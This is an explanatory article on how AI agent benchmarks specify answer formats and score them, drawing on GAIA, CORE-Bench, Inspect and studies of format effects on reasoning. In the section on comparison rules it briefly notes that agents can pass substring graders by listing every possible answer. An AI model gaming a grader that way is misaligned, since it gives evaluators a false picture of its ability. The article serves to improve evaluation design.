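# How AI agent benchmarks specify answer formats, and when strict format checks are fair

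## How an agent's answer becomes a score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. The tasks resemble small jobs, such as finding a figure on a website, reanalysing a dataset or repairing a program. Older benchmarks mostly had a model choose among options or write a passage of text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may reason, write code and run commands before it delivers anything, and that the benchmark then compares the final outcome with a known correct one.

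The grader, which turns the agent's output into a score, can be a program, a language model or a person. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that depart from the expected pattern. A language model used as a grader, or model judge, can handle free wording, but it costs more and its verdicts can vary between runs. Human experts give the most trustworthy grades but are slow and expensive.

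Benchmark authors use programs to grade answers partly because there are so many of them. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, put 142 questions about Australian clinical rules to 28 models under two conditions, which produced 7,952 answers. A program can also regrade stored answers. Epstein discovered that one reference answer was out of date, corrected it, and rescored the stored replies without running the models again.

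A grading program cannot read an answer as a person does, so the benchmark has to fix the answer's form in advance. An agent can then do the whole job correctly and still score zero because its answer had the wrong form or because the grader checked for something the task never mentioned.

### The steps of grading

Automatic grading usually follows the same steps. The task's author writes an output specification, the part of the task that fixes the form of the answer: file, path, keys, column names, types, units and precision. The agent produces its output, which may include a page of reasoning around the answer. The grader's parser extracts the answer, for example by taking the last line that begins "Exact answer:". Normalisation then puts the answer in a common form by converting capitals to lowercase, removing spaces or turning "1,250" into 1250. The grader compares the result with the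 reference answer and records a score.

The parser alone can change scores substantially. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistic reasoning problems, the grader compares answers with the key by position, so a model that omits one line can lose credit for a whole row of items. Adding a light parser that repaired superficial faults, such as item labels left in the answers, raised the score of the model GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores for runs that were already clean did not change.

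Normalisation varies just as much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train models. In one audit from the survey, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

Mechanical rules can also repair only some wording mismatches. Epstein found that exact matching failed models for writing "the entire limb" where the key was "entire_limb". On nine questions with free-text answers, 107 model-question pairs were wrong even with the governing rule in the prompt. A normaliser for case, underscores, dashes and leading articles recovered only 25, since most of the others were paraphrases. Epstein then gave the nine questions fixed lists of options and reran every model, and the count fell from 107 to 16.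 But a list makes guessing possible, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so Epstein could not tell how much of the fall came from removing the wording problem.

Benchmarks differ on what happens when the parser can't read a model's reply. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats this as the model's failure. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, output in the wrong format scores zero and stays in the average. If a model judge's verdict is unreadable, however, the answer is left unscored and dropped from the average. Epstein excludes unreadable replies and reports them separately. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

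### The forms an answer can take

Five forms cover most agent benchmarks. The examples below are invented.

- A short final answer, on a line with a fixed opening: `FINAL ANSWER: 1250`. The parser searches for the opening words and takes what follows.
- A JSON object, which is text arranged as named fields: `{"cost_usd": 1250}`. Here `cost_usd` is a required key, a name that the grader looks up literally. If the agent writes `cost` instead, the lookup finds nothing. Epstein's benchmark uses named fields, and every field has to match.
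- A data file with named columns: `results.csv` with the columns `gene` and `p_value`. In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks, one category of failure is a file that does not match the required schema, meaning the list of fields and types that the file must have.
- A submission through a tool: `submit(answer=1250)`. The agent calls a function that the benchmark provides and passes the answer to it. Such a tool can double as a validator, a check of form that the agent can run, or that replies with errors, before grading.
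- Code that the grader runs against tests: a function `total_cost()` that must return 1250. In Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, each task has a test script that writes a numerical reward to a file.

In coding tasks, the output specification is easy to overlook because it includes the names and locations that the tests use. A correct function with the wrong name fails, just as a correct value under the wrong key does.

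### GAIA's template and scorer

GAIA is an early and influential example of a fixed template. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, many of which require searching the web or reading an attached file. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Agents have since caught up with people. The top entry on GAIA's own leaderboard, dated June 2026, scores 93.36% on the test questions.

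Mialon and colleagues wrote questions with a single short answer so that grading would be "automated, fast, and factual". They objected that human grading becomes less feasible as tasks get harder, and that using a model as a judge requires a stronger model than the one under test.

Under the system prompt, which precedes each question, the model must report its thoughts and then finish with "FINAL ANSWER:" and the answer. The answer must be a number, as short a string as possible, or a comma-separated list of numbers and/or strings. Numbers must omit thousands commas and units such as dollar or percent signs. Strings must omit articles and abbreviations, and any digits must be written in plain text. Each list element follows the rules for its type. A question can override the rules on numbers and strings. Mialon and colleagues reported that GPT-4-level models followed the format easily.

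Teams that enter the leaderboard upload a file with one answer per question, so they extract the final answer themselves, and the official scorer starts at normalisation. The scorer code, on the site of the AI company Hugging Face, chooses its treatment by looking at the type of the reference:

- If the reference is a number, the code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, converts what remains to a number and tests for equality. An answer that will not convert becomes infinity, which matches no ordinary reference.
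- If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the code splits both answers at those characters. The two lists must have the same length, and their elements must match in order.
- Any other reference is a string. The code deletes spaces and punctuation and lowers capitals, so "sea gull" matches "seagull".

This scorer is more lenient than the prompt about some rules but not others. It accepts "$1,250", which breaks two of the prompt's rules, but rejects an answer with an added article because the code doesn't remove articles. Deleting punctuation can also make different answers match, so "C" would be accepted when the reference is "C++".

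The list rule conflicts with a sample question in the paper by Mialon and colleagues. As printed there, the question asks for an astronaut's surname and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The reference answer is "White; 5876". If an agent follows the instruction and writes "White; 5,876", the scorer splits its answer into three parts and marks it wrong because the reference has two.

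### One answer through five comparisons

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong (a false negative) or a wrong answer right (a false positive). The reason for a false negative often looks trivial. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) gives an example in which strict matching rejected "Manuel Noriega" because the reference answer was "Noriega". Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found "115 students" marked wrong because the list of accepted answers contained only "115".

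Loosening the comparison removes some false negatives but usually adds some false positives. Suppose an agent is asked what a machine cost in US dollars and answers "about 1,250 USD", and the reference answer is 1250. Most people would accept the agent's answer. The table shows how five comparisons score it.

| Comparison | Verdict on "about 1,250 USD" | Wrong answers it would accept |
|---|---|---|
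| Raw exact match: the text must be identical | Rejects | None, if the reference is right |
| Normalised match, by GAIA's scorer | Rejects: the words block conversion to a number | "1250%"; "12,50" (twelve and a half, with a decimal comma) |
| Numeric tolerance of 1%, after a parser extracts the number | Accepts | "1,240 USD"; "1,250 EUR" |
| Substring match: the text must contain "1250" | Rejects: the comma interrupts the digits | "12500"; "not 1250"; a list of guesses that includes 1250 |
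| Model judge | Probably accepts, unless it objects to "about" | Hard to predict; perhaps "1,250 EUR" |

Exact match, in the general sense, accepts only an answer identical to the reference, with or without prior normalisation. GAIA uses a form of it that Mialon and colleagues call "quasi exact match".

Which errors a scorer misses depends on how it normalises answers. Inspect offers a numeric comparison that removes currency symbols and thousands separators, much as GAIA's does. The comparison keeps the percent sign because "60%" is ambiguous, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documentation. GAIA's scorer removes the percent sign, so it treats "1250%" and "1250" as the same answer.

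A tolerance suits measured quantities, where small differences come from rounding or random variation in the analysis, but it suits counts badly. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted answers that were off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, which is harmless for a distance in metres but wrong for a number of votes.

UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes substring matching as a search for the target anywhere in the output. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, uses both substring matching and a model judge. Zhu and colleagues warn that a substring check must handle negation and agents that list every possible answer. The risk is large when the parser is also careless. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested a faulty mathematics checker that accepted a response if the correct number appeared anywhere before the final answer. The checker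 passed 83% of the wrong answers in the test, while a strict version passed none.

A model judge is the only one of the five that assesses the answer's meaning, but it makes mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same set rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Another model in the survey erred mostly the other way, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones. These figures come from short mathematics answers, so they are a poor guide to how often a judge would err on an agent's report or data file.

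### Four ways correct work scores zero

A format failure is an answer with wholly or partly correct content that the grader rejects or marks down because of its form. One way to measure the loss is to grade the same outputs twice. The strict score counts an answer only if it meets the output specification, while the content score depends only on the answer's substance. The difference between the two scores is the size of the loss, but it doesn't show who caused it. There are four different causes.

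The agent may have ignored a format that the task stated clearly. Zhu and colleagues count this as a true failure of the agent, and Inspect scores it that way. It seems to be common. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, 75.0% of the runs that did not pass had an invalid format, such as broken JSON, missing required fields or wrong filenames. But one run could have several faults, and 95.4% of these runs also failed to write correctly to a tool such as the calendar or email. So the 75.0% figure does not show how many runs had correct content and failed only on format.

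Ambiguous formats leave the agent to guess. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints a GAIA question that asks "how many thousand hours" a runner would need to cover the distance to the Moon, then asks for the result to the nearest 1000 hours. An agent that calculates 17,000 hours could reasonably write 17 or 17000, but the scorer can accept only one of these because it has a single reference number.

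Sometimes the grader checks a requirement that the task never stated. Anthropic describes a case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task can ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests look for it at one particular path. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a correct diagnosis that failed because it lacked section headings that the grader searched for but the task hadn't asked for. It is worse when the grading contradicts the task. According to Anthropic, the evaluator METR found that some of its own tasks asked agents to reach a stated score but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. One remedy is to update the instruction when the tests change, so that it specifies what they check. *TerminalWorld* (2026), another command-line benchmark, does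 this.

Finally, a bug in the grader can fail an agent that did exactly what a clear instruction asked, as in the "White; 5,876" case. Pagadala and colleagues found a more damaging bug while measuring whether a wrong hint earlier in a conversation lowers a model's accuracy. In a synthetic test, the grader marked 154 of 400 answers right without the hint and none of 400 with it, which looked like a large effect. But every answer marked wrong was correct. The prompt had told the model to put a source marker after its answer, and the parser failed to remove the marker before the comparison. After the researchers deleted the marker and reran the same parser, all 800 answers were marked right and the effect disappeared.

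A bug in the parser can also cause it to record an answer the model rejected. The parser in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) at first did this in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. In one, the model chose option E and then ruled out A, but the parser recorded A.

Such faults are easy to blame on the agent, since a zero doesn't show what caused it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of one suite of coding tasks, 24 of which caused false negatives. In all but one case, the developers had first attributed the discrepancy to the model.

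## Does asking for a format make models reason worse?

The failures described so far affect only how the agent's work is graded, but a format requirement might also make the work itself worse. A model that has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field names while it solves a problem may solve it less well, and then even a perfect grader would give it a lower score.

Most experiments use short questions rather than long agent tasks. They suggest that asking for an elaborate format makes some small or older models reason much worse, while format requirements have almost no effect on several recent commercial models. Most of the loss disappears when the model reasons first and formats its answer afterwards.

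### The 2024 experiments and a vendor's reply

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, joining the last letters of a list of words, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. It also tested them on four classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

Tam and colleagues compared free text with three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the model answered freely and converted its answer in a second step. At the middle level, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The strictest level was JSON mode, a provider's setting that makes the model produce valid JSON. They assumed that JSON mode works by constrained decoding, which blocks any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format.

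The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent. Tam and colleagues reported JSON mode for only three of these models.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | – |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, although LLaMA did better in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON. The two-step method did nearly as well as free text for most models. Format restrictions often helped on classification tasks. Gemini's accuracy on the diagnosis task rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited the possible answers.

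Some of the largest drops have more specific causes than the burden of formatting. Claude 3 Haiku's 23.4% coincided with parsing errors in 60% of its replies. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text and 1.8% in JSON mode, where every reply put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it reasoned. But parsing errors don't explain every drop. LLaMA fell from 70.1% to 28.0% on the same task when the prompt requested JSON, and only 0.15% of those replies failed to parse.

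In November 2024, Kurt rejected the paper's conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company with a commercial interest in the answer. The company's chief executive, Rémi Louf, co-maintains Outlines, a library that forces model output into a set structure, and presented the library in a 2024 talk, *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation*.

Kurt's main objection was that the prompts for free text and JSON mode differed, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the format. The JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task included an instruction to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt also objected to the parser, Claude 3 Haiku, which Tam and colleagues had used to extract the answers and had called perfect. On one set of stored free-text replies, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude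 and 61% with a broader pattern that Kurt wrote by hand.

When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on LLaMA 3 8B, structured output scored slightly higher: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters and 44% against 41% on swaps. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point gap is about six answers. Both last-letter runs prompted the model for JSON, but only one enforced it, so that comparison measures the effect of enforcement and can't show whether asking for JSON makes the model reason worse.

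### Lost reasoning and lost parsing

A single score combines losses from worse reasoning with losses from format errors, and the two need different remedies. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in free text. When the task requires JSON, a careful reader who ignores formatting finds 760 correct answers. The content score has fallen from 80% to 76%, so the model has lost 4 percentage points through worse reasoning.

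Now suppose that the parser can't read 5% of the JSON outputs, which is 50 of them. If those outputs are right as often as the rest, 38 of them hold correct answers that score zero. The strict score is

0.76 × 0.95 = 0.722, or about 72%.

Of the 7.8-point drop, 4.0 points come from reasoning and 3.8 from parsing. A better parser or a validator could recover only the 3.8 points lost to parsing.

The calculation depends on how many of the 50 unreadable outputs we assume were right. The strict score would be 71% if all of them were right and 76% if all were wrong, in which case parsing failures would not have lowered the score. Unreadable outputs may well come from the hardest questions, so someone has to read them to find out how many were right.

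Free-text answers also need to be extracted carefully. In one of Tam and colleagues' checks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% on GSM8K in free text when a text pattern extracted the answers and 75.5% when the model parser did. Its 49.3% when asked for JSON would have looked like an improvement over the lower score.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured this split on real data. They first graded MATH-500 with a program and found that format requirements lowered scores by 10.1 points on average. The program rejected correct answers such as "10%" for 10 and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" for "3,5,7", and it made such mistakes more often on formatted replies than on free text. When a model judged the answers instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent damage to reasoning was grading error. The judge, GPT-5.4 nano, was also one of the models tested,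 but Lee and colleagues also found losses on two multiple-choice sets that needed no judge.

### The request and the constraint

Lee and colleagues also asked whether the harm comes from the prompt that requests a format or from constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest:

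p′(token) = p(token) ÷ (total probability of all valid tokens), if the token is valid; otherwise 0.

Suppose a model has written `{"answer": ` and gives a 70% probability to starting a sentence of reasoning, 20% to the digit 4 and 10% to the digit 7. A format that requires a number there rules out the sentence and raises the probabilities of 4 and 7 to 67% and 33%. The output will be valid, but the model has to choose a number before it has worked one out.

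To separate the two causes, Lee and colleagues ran the same format-requesting prompt with the constraint off and on, and compared both with free text. They tested 72 combinations of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), four formats and three sets of questions (MATH-500, graduate-level science and logic puzzles). The request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the constraint lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it under the request alone.

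The constraint raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but it did not recover the accuracy lost relative to free text. Content accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% without the constraint and 55.7% with it. A strict grader would still have scored the constrained runs much higher, because it would have rejected nearly half of the unconstrained outputs.

The next table gives each model's average free-text accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points under the two conditions. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, enforcement was available only for JSON.

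| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| *Closed* | | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
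| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The three newer closed models did no worse on average when asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved mainly on the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have helped them work through the clues more reliably.

Constraints lower scores only slightly on average, but that average can hide severe failures such as GPT-5.4 nano's 15.9-point drop. Under enforced XML, the model lost 59 points on MATH-500 because it filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of calculating. It did not collapse this way under enforced JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its structured output mainly on JSON.

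Format requests probably hurt the open-weight models partly because they change how much working a model writes out. The formatted reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, whether the reply got shorter or longer. The open-weight models were fairly small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Spare capacity and long schemas

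*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) proposes that formatting and reasoning draw on the same limited capacity, which would explain why only some models lose accuracy. A format would then lower accuracy slightly on problems that are easy for a model and a lot on problems near the limit of its ability.

Fan tested this on 100 hard competition problems with a 1,774-character JSON instruction. The instruction called for a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, a list of known values, every step with a check, and finally the answer. Because a long prompt might worsen reasoning by itself, Fan also wrote a 1,280-character control prompt that called for the same content in ordinary prose.

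Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of the problems with a short free-text prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3% respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three. On GSM8K, which was easy for all the models, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

Much of Haiku's loss came from Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached. The schema puts the final answer last, so a truncated reply may not include it. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free text. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's explanation, because none of its replies reached the limit and the higher limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

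The length of the schema mattered more than the use of JSON. With only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for free text in the same batch of runs. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that Haiku 4.5 lost nothing, since their schemas were similarly simple. But a schema with an answer field and no place for reasoning cut GPT-4o's score from 56.3% to 17.0%. A benchmark that allows only a JSON object containing the answer could lower scores more than one that requires several fields, unless the model can reason elsewhere.

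Fan's account has some weak points. Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate in free text, so "capacity" must mean something other than accuracy. Fan points to efficiency, since Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens on the problems that both models solved, while Haiku needed 665. Sonnet's resilience also did not fully replicate. Two later runs with the long schema scored 60% and 63%, against 93% in the original batch, while Sonnet's scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan blames a change in the provider's service. Even if that is right, the change made Sonnet more sensitive to format, because only the long-schema score fell.

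Fan also reports that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 96.2% in free text but 91.0% with JSON on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Pooling these results with those from a science benchmark gives p = 0.024, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory, so the evidence that formats hurt the strongest models is weak.

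### What "43 of 48" counts

Fan cites a study that seems to contradict the idea that asking for a format generally makes models reason worse. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They reached 48 by testing GPT-4o on eight tasks in three formats and counting each of the 24 combinations twice, once with a significance threshold of 0.05 and once with 0.1.

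Format had an effect in two of the 24 combinations at the stricter threshold, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the looser threshold, where chance would produce about two. Two of the three effects were drops in accuracy, from 99.2% to 96.5% with JSON on object tracking and from 83.1% to 79.1% with YAML on a coding task. The third was a rise from 94.0% to 97.7% with YAML on the last-letter task.

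Yuan and colleagues avoided the unequal prompts Kurt complained about by asking for the same two parts, reasoning and answer, in every format. But finding no effect doesn't rule one out. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and even this eight-point difference was not statistically significant. On several other tasks, GPT-4o was already close to 100%, and Fan would expect a required format to do little harm there. Yuan and colleagues found effects in 7 of 24 cases with smaller models, and no notable effects with o3, a model that reasons at length before it replies.

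### Reasoning first, formatting second

If the harm comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should reduce it. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the open-weight models. In one, the model answered in free text and a second call reformatted the answer. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations over a single formatted reply and worsened two. In the other, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before its formatted reply, which improved 43 combinations and worsened 11. Some of that gain came from the additional reasoning, but when the free-text baseline also had a scratchpad, no model lost more than about three points on average on any of the three question sets. Most of the loss from formatting remained when the prompt included examples or a description of the schema.

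Fan got a similar result by telling the model, in a single prompt, to solve the problem first and then fill in the JSON. This recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a tool call, the model wrote no reasoning before the call and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text.

An agent usually reads files, runs code and reasons over many steps before it writes an answer file or calls a submission tool, so it tends to separate reasoning from formatting. An agent benchmark's output specification is therefore probably a greater risk to the agent's grade than to the quality of its analysis. None of these experiments tested this on long agent tasks, where format failures can also come from something as simple as a wrong filename.

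### When one version of an agent knows the format better

A required answer format can distort a comparison even when it doesn't harm reasoning. If one version of an agent has better information about how to write the answer, it can score higher without being better at the task.

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, ran into this problem with agents that answer questions about a payments database by writing queries in the language SQL. Ye compared four arms, or versions of the set-up:

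- the database alone;
- lookup tools whose documentation Ye had emptied;
- the full manual pasted into the prompt;
- lookup tools with working documentation, which Ye calls a contract.

With the model GLM-5.3-flash, the contract arm answered 55.1% of the hard questions correctly and the pasted-manual arm 22.9%.

All four arms received the same instruction about answer format, but Ye notes that the contract also states an answer format, and that the arms without it "improvise one". Suppose two arms each calculate the right fee in 60 of 100 tasks. The first always writes the answer as a bare number, such as "0.35", but the second writes "0.35 EUR" or "roughly 0.35" in 15 of its correct answers. A strict grader would score the first arm 60% and the second 45%, and the difference could be mistaken for better data analysis.

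Similarly, in a pilot of 12 tasks, Ye used his or her own normaliser, which was stricter than the benchmark's. The contract showed a statistically significant advantage under this normaliser, but the official scoring rules did not support that result. Ye switched to the official scorer for the main experiment.

Ye then checked how much the official scorer's tolerance affected the results. With Claude Sonnet 5, 40.5% of the pasted-manual arm's correct hard answers would have failed an exact match, compared with 10.6% of the contract arm's. Some of this difference was not due to format, because the tolerance had also let some wrong values through. Ye estimated that correcting for those wrong values would change every comparison between the contract and another arm by less than 3 points, while the gaps ranged from 13.7 to 45.5 points. The benchmark's own grading of the GLM answers, against reference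 answers that Ye could not see, gave the contract 51.9% and the pasted manual 18.8%. Differences in answer format therefore explain very little of the contract's advantage in the main experiment, though they were enough to create a false advantage in the pilot.

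## CORE-Bench: questions as required keys, and numbers graded by an interval

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce a published result from the paper's own code and data. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. Each paper yields three tasks with the same questions but different amounts of help. In the easy version, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. In CORE-Bench Hard, it receives the code, the data and a README file, and has to install the software and work out what to run. Half of the papers are for developing agents, so a test score on CORE-Bench Hard is calculated over 45 tasks.

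CORE-Bench requires whole sentences as keys and grades numbers using a statistical interval. The keys caused trouble for the weak agents of 2024, and the interval later wrongly failed some strong agents.

### Copying the question exactly

The agent writes its answers in a file called `report.json`, in which each required key is the full text of a question. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, reprint part of a real prompt. With its first key replaced by a description, the list of keys looks like this:

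```
Fill in all of the following fields: dict_keys([
  [a similar key about the orange curve],
  'fig From the final result plot, report the label for the blue line.'])
```

The programming language Python adds the wrapper `dict_keys` when it prints a list of field names, and "fig" seems to mark questions about figures. The agent has to copy the sentence, including "fig" and the full stop, and put its answer beside it.

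A key of this kind specifies what the agent should report, which a short name such as `value_1` would not. But the keys can be long (one in the logs of Siegel and colleagues has more than 30 words), so an agent may miscopy them. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a version of the benchmark for UK AISI's Inspect software, a correct answer counted as wrong if the agent left the full stop off the key. Inspect Evals therefore strips trailing punctuation from keys and values before comparing them.

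Each paper has between one and eight questions, and a task passes only if every answer is right, so one miscopied key can fail the whole task. Siegel and colleagues also included at least one hard-to-guess question in each task, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer, to stop agents from passing by luck.

Text answers have to match the reference exactly, and sometimes the data type matters too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose reference answer was the text "True". An agent could instead write JSON's true/false value, which has no quotation marks, so they changed the grader to convert that value to text before comparing.

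In 2024, Siegel and colleagues found that AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, sometimes wrote no `report.json` or used the wrong keys. They built a modified version, CORE-Agent, with a validator that checks that the file exists and has the right keys. Its prompt also tells the agent to give only the number or exact text the question asks for. On the easy tasks, the score rose from 35.6% to 60.0% with GPT-4o and from 8.9% to 44.4% with GPT-4o-mini. CORE-Agent's prompt also had hints about reading PDFs and figures, so these gains don't show how much the validator contributed. The validator is part of CORE-Agent's scaffold, not the benchmark, so an agent with a different scaffold has to get the keys right without it.

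### An interval from three runs

Some research code produces a slightly different number each time it runs, for example because it trains a model from a random starting point. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time. The agent's number passes if it falls inside the interval.

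To derive the interval, suppose that results are normally distributed around a true mean with standard deviation σ. A new result will differ from x̄, the average of n earlier runs, because the new run varies randomly, with variance σ², and because the average is only an estimate of the true mean, with variance σ²/n. These two errors are independent, so the variance of the difference is their sum, σ²(1 + 1/n).

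Nobody knows σ, so the formula uses s, the standard deviation of the earlier runs, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. Three runs give only a rough estimate. To allow for this, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom and is 4.303, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution with known σ. The interval is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = x̄ ± 4.303 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ x̄ ± 4.97s.

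Nadgir and colleagues print Python code for the same calculation.

Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 0.912, 0.913 and 0.914. The mean is 0.913, and

s = √[((−0.001)² + 0² + 0.001²) ÷ 2] = 0.001.

The interval is 0.913 ± 0.00497, or about 0.908 to 0.918. An agent that obtains 0.915 passes, and so does one that rounds its result to 0.91. An agent that writes 0.913 as a percentage, 91.3, fails.

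Even when its assumptions hold, this rule rejects about 5% of correct reproductions. That affects few tasks, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. The rule can also be far too lenient when results vary a lot. Siegel and colleagues left out one paper whose code gave a probability of 0.42 in one run and 0.78 in the next. If a third run had given 0.60, the interval would have been −0.29 to 1.49, which includes every possible probability.

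### When all three runs agree

The other 164 questions have the same answer every time. If that answer is a number, s = 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, so the grader accepts only that exact value. The grader allows the most error for the results that vary most.

A correct answer can miss that point because of floating-point error. Computers store most decimals approximately, and another software version may add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digit. Rounding causes larger differences. One CORE-Bench question asks for the area under a curve, a measure of how well a method ranks its predictions. According to Nadgir and colleagues, the plot's title gives the value unrounded and its legend gives it to three decimal places. Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 0.4929241 in three scaffolds and submitted 0.493 each time. The question does not specify how many digits to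 report, but an interval of zero width can accept only one of the two values.

Nadgir and colleagues made two general changes to the numeric rule in CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. They extended the interval at both ends by about one part in 100,000, the default tolerance in the Python library NumPy. They also accepted an unrounded answer when the reference was rounded. Since December 2025, Inspect Evals has instead rounded the agent's answer to the precision of the reference. The table applies these rules to three invented cases based on the question about the curve.

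| Reference | Agent's answer | Original rule | v1.1's general rules | Inspect Evals' rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4929241 | 0.49292410000001 | Rejects | Accept | Accepts |
| 0.493 | 0.4929241 | Rejects | Accept | Accepts |
| 0.4929241 | 0.493 | Rejects | Reject | Rejects |

Neither repair helps an agent that reports fewer digits than the reference. The values in the last row differ by about 0.00008, while NumPy's tolerance allows only about 0.000005. For the real question, Nadgir and colleagues listed both values as correct. A general rule that accepted any correctly rounded answer would also accept 0.5.

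Stating the precision in the task avoids the problem. Nadgir and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, in which people reproduced results from 20 papers with or without an agent's help. Participants were told to report the exact output without rounding, and it was then rounded to the paper's number of decimals for comparison. If the values still differed, the participants ran the code twice more and calculated a prediction interval. Of 50 attempts, 26 matched the paper directly and another 7 matched using the interval, so allowing for random variation was still useful.

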